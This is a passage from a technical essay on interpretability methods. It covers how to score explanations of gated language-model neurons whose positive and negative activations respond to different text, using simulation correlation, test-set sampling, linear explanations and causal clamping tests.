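M⁺ and M⁻ are the sizes of the largest positive and negative activations. They are necessary because a prediction of 10 from the simulator means an activation of 8 on the positive side of this neuron and −7 on the negative side. If the explanation for both sides is "coast words" and the simulator predicts 10 for each, ŝ is 8 − 7 = 1 on all four coast words, and its correlation with the activations is zero. The test needs only the existing simulator's predictions on a shared set of texts, but there is no published example of it.

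The problem is worst for neurons whose positive and negative sides respond to related text, because texts from one side are then the most likely to fit a loose description of the other. If the sides are unrelated, as when one responds to "Times" and the other to words that introduce lists, scoring each side separately will usually be enough.

More recent work still evaluates the sides one at a time. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat every gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. They justify this with the neuron's weights. When the gate is wide open, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is roughly

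g × u = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)²

A large positive activation requires the residual stream to lie along the sum of the input and gate weights, and a large negative activation requires it to lie along their difference. These two directions are nearly at right angles in most neurons. Transcoders tend to learn features for both directions, even though they are trained without information about signs. In Gemma 3 4B, a neuron that matched any transcoder feature typically matched two, one for each sign.

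Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested how well a feature's activating texts can be told apart from those of other features. On the strongest activations, single sides of neurons did about as well as transcoder features. This measures whether a side is coherent enough to describe, but it doesn't test a written description or whether two descriptions fit together.

### Which texts to test on

A two-sided test set needs four groups of texts, all different from those used to write the description:

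| Group | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Highest activations | The positive description misses its own side, or the negative one wrongly applies to it |
| Lowest activations | The same, with the signs reversed |
| Middle ranges of both signs | The description fits only the extremes |
| Random text | The description is too broad |

The middle ranges matter because descriptions often fail there. When Shabalin and Piotrowski drew texts from the whole range of activations, the results for neurons fell noticeably further than those for transcoder features. In its tests of sparse autoencoder features, the research group EleutherAI divided the positive activations into ten equal groups, took five texts from each, and added twenty texts on which the feature was inactive. The same scheme would work for neurons, but a gated neuron would also need its negative activations divided this way.

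Using so many extreme texts distorts the score. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures in two ways. They either removed half of the labels marking where a concept is present, or added as many wrong labels as there were right ones. Both changes make the labels worse, so a sound measure should give a lower score. On uniformly sampled inputs, correlation fell for more than 99 per cent of neurons in both tests. When half the inputs came from the top 0.2 per cent, it fell for 88 per cent of neurons with labels removed, but for only 60 per cent with wrong labels added. Top-and-random testing therefore often fails to penalise descriptions that are too broad.

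Other measures, including the F1 score, also passed both checks, but most of them would count an activation of −7 as inactive, which is another reason to keep correlation. A third check, suited to two-sided scores, would be to replace every signed prediction with its absolute value and see whether the score falls. In the ten-token example, the signed score falls from 0.99 to 0.

Oikarinen and colleagues note that researchers can keep the extra extreme texts if they correct for them. In a weighted correlation, each text gets the weight

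weight = group's share of ordinary text / group's share of the test set

Suppose 20 of 100 test texts come from the top 0.1 per cent and 40 from a group that makes up 90 per cent of ordinary text. The correction gives them weights of 0.005 and 2.25, so one ordinary text counts as much as 450 extreme ones. A few errors on ordinary texts can move the score a lot, so a reliable result needs many more ordinary texts. The correction also leaves rare negative activations with almost no effect on the signed score. They still account for almost all of the variation in the negative score, so researchers should report both scores.

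The choice of texts within each group adds noise to the scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between sparse autoencoder features. When the researchers changed only the random draw of activating examples, the estimate for simulation scores was about zero (−0.02 in one model and −0.05 in the other), and the ten best features in one draw were no more likely than chance to be among the ten best in another. Rewording the explanations had little effect on the scores, with estimates of 0.86 and 0.93. If neurons behave the same way, a positive score of 0.7 and a negative score of 0.5 from a single draw don't show that the positive description is better. Researchers would have to repeat the draw several times and report the spread.

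Researchers could decide how many texts are enough by using a method from *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). The method is to generate artificial neurons whose true score is known, estimate that score 1,000 times from samples of a given size, and record the 95th percentile of the errors.

Scores from different simulators aren't comparable. Choi and colleagues' automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 with the simulator they had trained and 0.38 with a larger Llama model that they only prompted.

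### Linear explanations

Oikarinen and Weng, who showed that the top images account for little of a neuron's effect in ResNet-50, also proposed a kind of explanation that covers the whole range. A linear explanation is a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

P is the probability that a concept is present in an image, taken from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each neuron, the method first fits weights for thousands of concepts to the activations on all training images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a short list by repeatedly trying the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and adding the one that helps most. It stops at ten concepts, or when no addition improves the correlation on separate images by at least 0.02.

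In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, these explanations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. Oikarinen and Weng also adapted OpenAI's more direct test, which puts the predicted activations into the running network:

ablation score = 1 − Σ|loss with predictions − original loss| / Σ|loss with the mean − original loss|

A score of 1 means the predictions work as well as the real activations, and 0 means they do no better than the neuron's mean activation. Linear explanations scored 0.07 and the best earlier method scored 0.02, so even the linear explanations captured little of what the network used.

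The formula works well for two-sided neurons. The formula for the coast neuron is 7 × "East coast" − 7 × "West coast", which gives the sign and size of both sides and gets a signed score of 0.99. Because it is a single prediction, it also avoids the problem of testing two descriptions separately.

The published method wasn't built for negative values and would probably miss them. Its search ranks concepts from the highest weight down, so a concept with a weight of −7 would come last among thousands, and the search would stop long before reaching it. Ranking by the absolute value of the weight would fix this. The tests also contained no large negative activations, because most of the networks were image models with ReLU and the others had plain GELU neurons. The charts of activation ranges begin at zero, and the count of "dead" neurons includes any neuron whose highest activation is below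 0.01, no matter how negative its activations are on other inputs.

*LINE* (2026), a later paper on image models, uses the same SigLIP predictions and correlation to compare four explanation methods. Using linear explanations in a language model would require a probability for every concept on every token, which a second language model could estimate. Apparently nobody has done this for gated neurons with signed weights.

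### Testing effects by clamping one side

A perfect simulation score shows only that a description predicts when the neuron is active. EleutherAI describes a feature in a Pythia model that was active on unrelated function words and punctuation marks but promoted "her", "she" and "herself". The correct description, that it promotes female pronouns, would fail any test based on activations.

A causal test of the negative side could work as follows:

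1. Run the model on the test texts and record the scores of likely next tokens.
2. Run it again with the neuron's negative activations clamped to zero and its positive ones unchanged.
3. Give a simulator the description, the texts and the list of next tokens, and have it predict how each score changed, from −10 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between predicted and real changes.

Suppose the coast neuron's output weights have a dot product of 0.1 with "Atlantic" and −0.1 with "Pacific". At an activation of −7, the neuron lowers the score of "Atlantic" by 0.7 and raises the score of "Pacific" by the same amount. The clamp reverses both changes after the two West Coast words. It has no direct effect on the other eight tokens, although attention may carry some of the effect to later ones. A simulator given only the explanation "East coast" has no basis for predicting any change. If the explanation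 also says that the neuron makes "Pacific" more likely after West Coast words, the simulator can predict where the scores change and in which direction.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) offers a convenient unit for such changes. It divides the change in the margin between two tokens' scores by the original margin. If "Pacific" originally led "Atlantic" by 2, the clamp's 1.4 reduction in that lead is an effect of 0.7. An effect above 1 means the other token now scores higher.

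Researchers have tried most parts of this test, but not the whole test. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues did the prediction step using contributions calculated from slopes, without changing the model. Separately, they set whole groups of neurons to zero. Zeroing a group labelled as working against southern capitals raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 98.4 per cent, as expected from its label. Zeroing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered it to 52.7 per cent.

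Arora and colleagues came closest to a one-sided test when they scaled the activation of the Llama neuron for "is" in statements about state capitals. That activation is negative in the traced prompt, so multiplying it by zero has the same effect as clamping the negative side, which is the side the neuron's description covers. The result fitted the description, but no simulator had predicted it.

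*Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a test of a feature's effects in which researchers change the feature during text generation and a language model rates how strongly a concept appears in the text. For a neuron with two sides, the model would have to rate the texts from positive and negative changes separately. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) shifts single activations from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.2 and concludes that the probability of the correct token changes predictably. If the change is nearly linear, researchers could estimate the effect of a clamp from one slope and skip the second run.

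### Replacement values and controls

The result of clamping a neuron depends on the replacement value. The coast neuron's mean is zero, so clamping to zero and clamping to the mean give the same result. But if a neuron is at −2 on nearly every token and at −9 on West Coast words, clamping it to zero also removes the steady −2 on other tokens. Replacing negative activations with the mean, about −2, removes only the additional −7 on West Coast words, so the mean is better for testing a description of the extremes.

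Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared different ways of replacing neurons' values in several models. In Mistral 7B, they replaced half of the values that attention heads compute before their output weights. Accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60 per cent to 48 per cent when the replacement was zero, 50 per cent when it was the mean and 51 per cent when it was each neuron's most common value. With values from random text, accuracy fell to between 18 and 27 per cent. These are attention neurons rather than MLP neurons, but most of them also have values spread evenly around zero. The results suggest that the choice between zero and the mean often matters little, and that values from unrelated text mostly add noise.

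A change in the output isn't evidence for a description unless other changes of the same size have different effects. Several controls would help:

- **The other side:** Clamping the positive activations should change predictions on East Coast words instead.
- **Another neuron:** It should be in the same layer, and the clamp should remove about the same total squared length from the residual stream.
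- **Another description:** A simulator that gets the description of an unrelated neuron should score about zero.
- **Matched texts:** "Portland, Oregon" and "Portland, Maine" share a word, but the two-sided description predicts opposite signs.

Kong and colleagues used controls like the second one when they clamped gate values, but to compare groups of neurons, not to test descriptions. A single neuron's effect may be too small to measure reliably, as the low ablation scores in ResNet-50 suggest. Researchers might therefore have to clamp groups of neurons with similar descriptions, each on the side that its description covers. Arora and colleagues often found neurons that respond to the same input tokens but push the output in opposite directions, and designed their grouping method to keep such neurons apart.

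### Cost and length

Two-sided scoring costs more, but the increase is small compared with the cost of producing and choosing the descriptions. Choi and colleagues estimate that scoring the final descriptions of every neuron in Llama on 25 texts per side takes 116 GPU hours, or about $210 at the price they paid. A joint test would run both descriptions of each neuron on the same texts. With 100 texts, it would cost four times as much, about $830 for the model or 0.2 cents per neuron. Producing and choosing the descriptions cost 4.6 cents per neuron.

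Simpler tests would be cheaper still. For a million features, EleutherAI estimated $4,700 for simulation with GPT-4o mini and $125 for a test in which a model only identifies which texts activate the feature. For a gated neuron, the model could classify each activation as strongly positive, strongly negative or neither. Nobody seems to have tried this version either.

Causal tests take the most compute. Clamping the positive and negative activations of every neuron separately on 100 texts would take about 92 million runs of Llama, so these tests make sense only for neurons that someone already has a reason to study.

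The extra content in a two-sided description raises its score on new texts only if it is right. This addresses the other objection, that a longer description can score higher just because it contains more. If the description of the coast neuron wrongly lists two of the unrelated words as triggers for the negative side, its signed score falls to 0.50, below the 0.79 for "East coast" alone.

Choosing the best of many descriptions is a more serious cause of inflated scores. The scores of descriptions that Choi and colleagues chose from 25 candidates changed by an average of 0.04 on fresh texts, usually downward. With 25 candidates for each sign, there are 625 possible pairs, so a joint score needs one set of texts for choosing the pair and another for computing the final score.

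A fair comparison would also give the one-sided description the same number of words. Oikarinen and Weng found that going from four concepts to five raised the average correlation from 0.355 to 0.377 in a fixed-length version of their method, so some gain from length alone is normal. They also used a rule that adds a concept only if it improves the correlation by at least 0.02, which would work for the second side too. With that rule, explanations averaged about six concepts in one image model and fewer than two in another. Many gated neurons that are active mainly on one side would keep a one-sided description, and the coast neuron, whose signed score rises from 0.79 to 0.99, would get a two-sided one.
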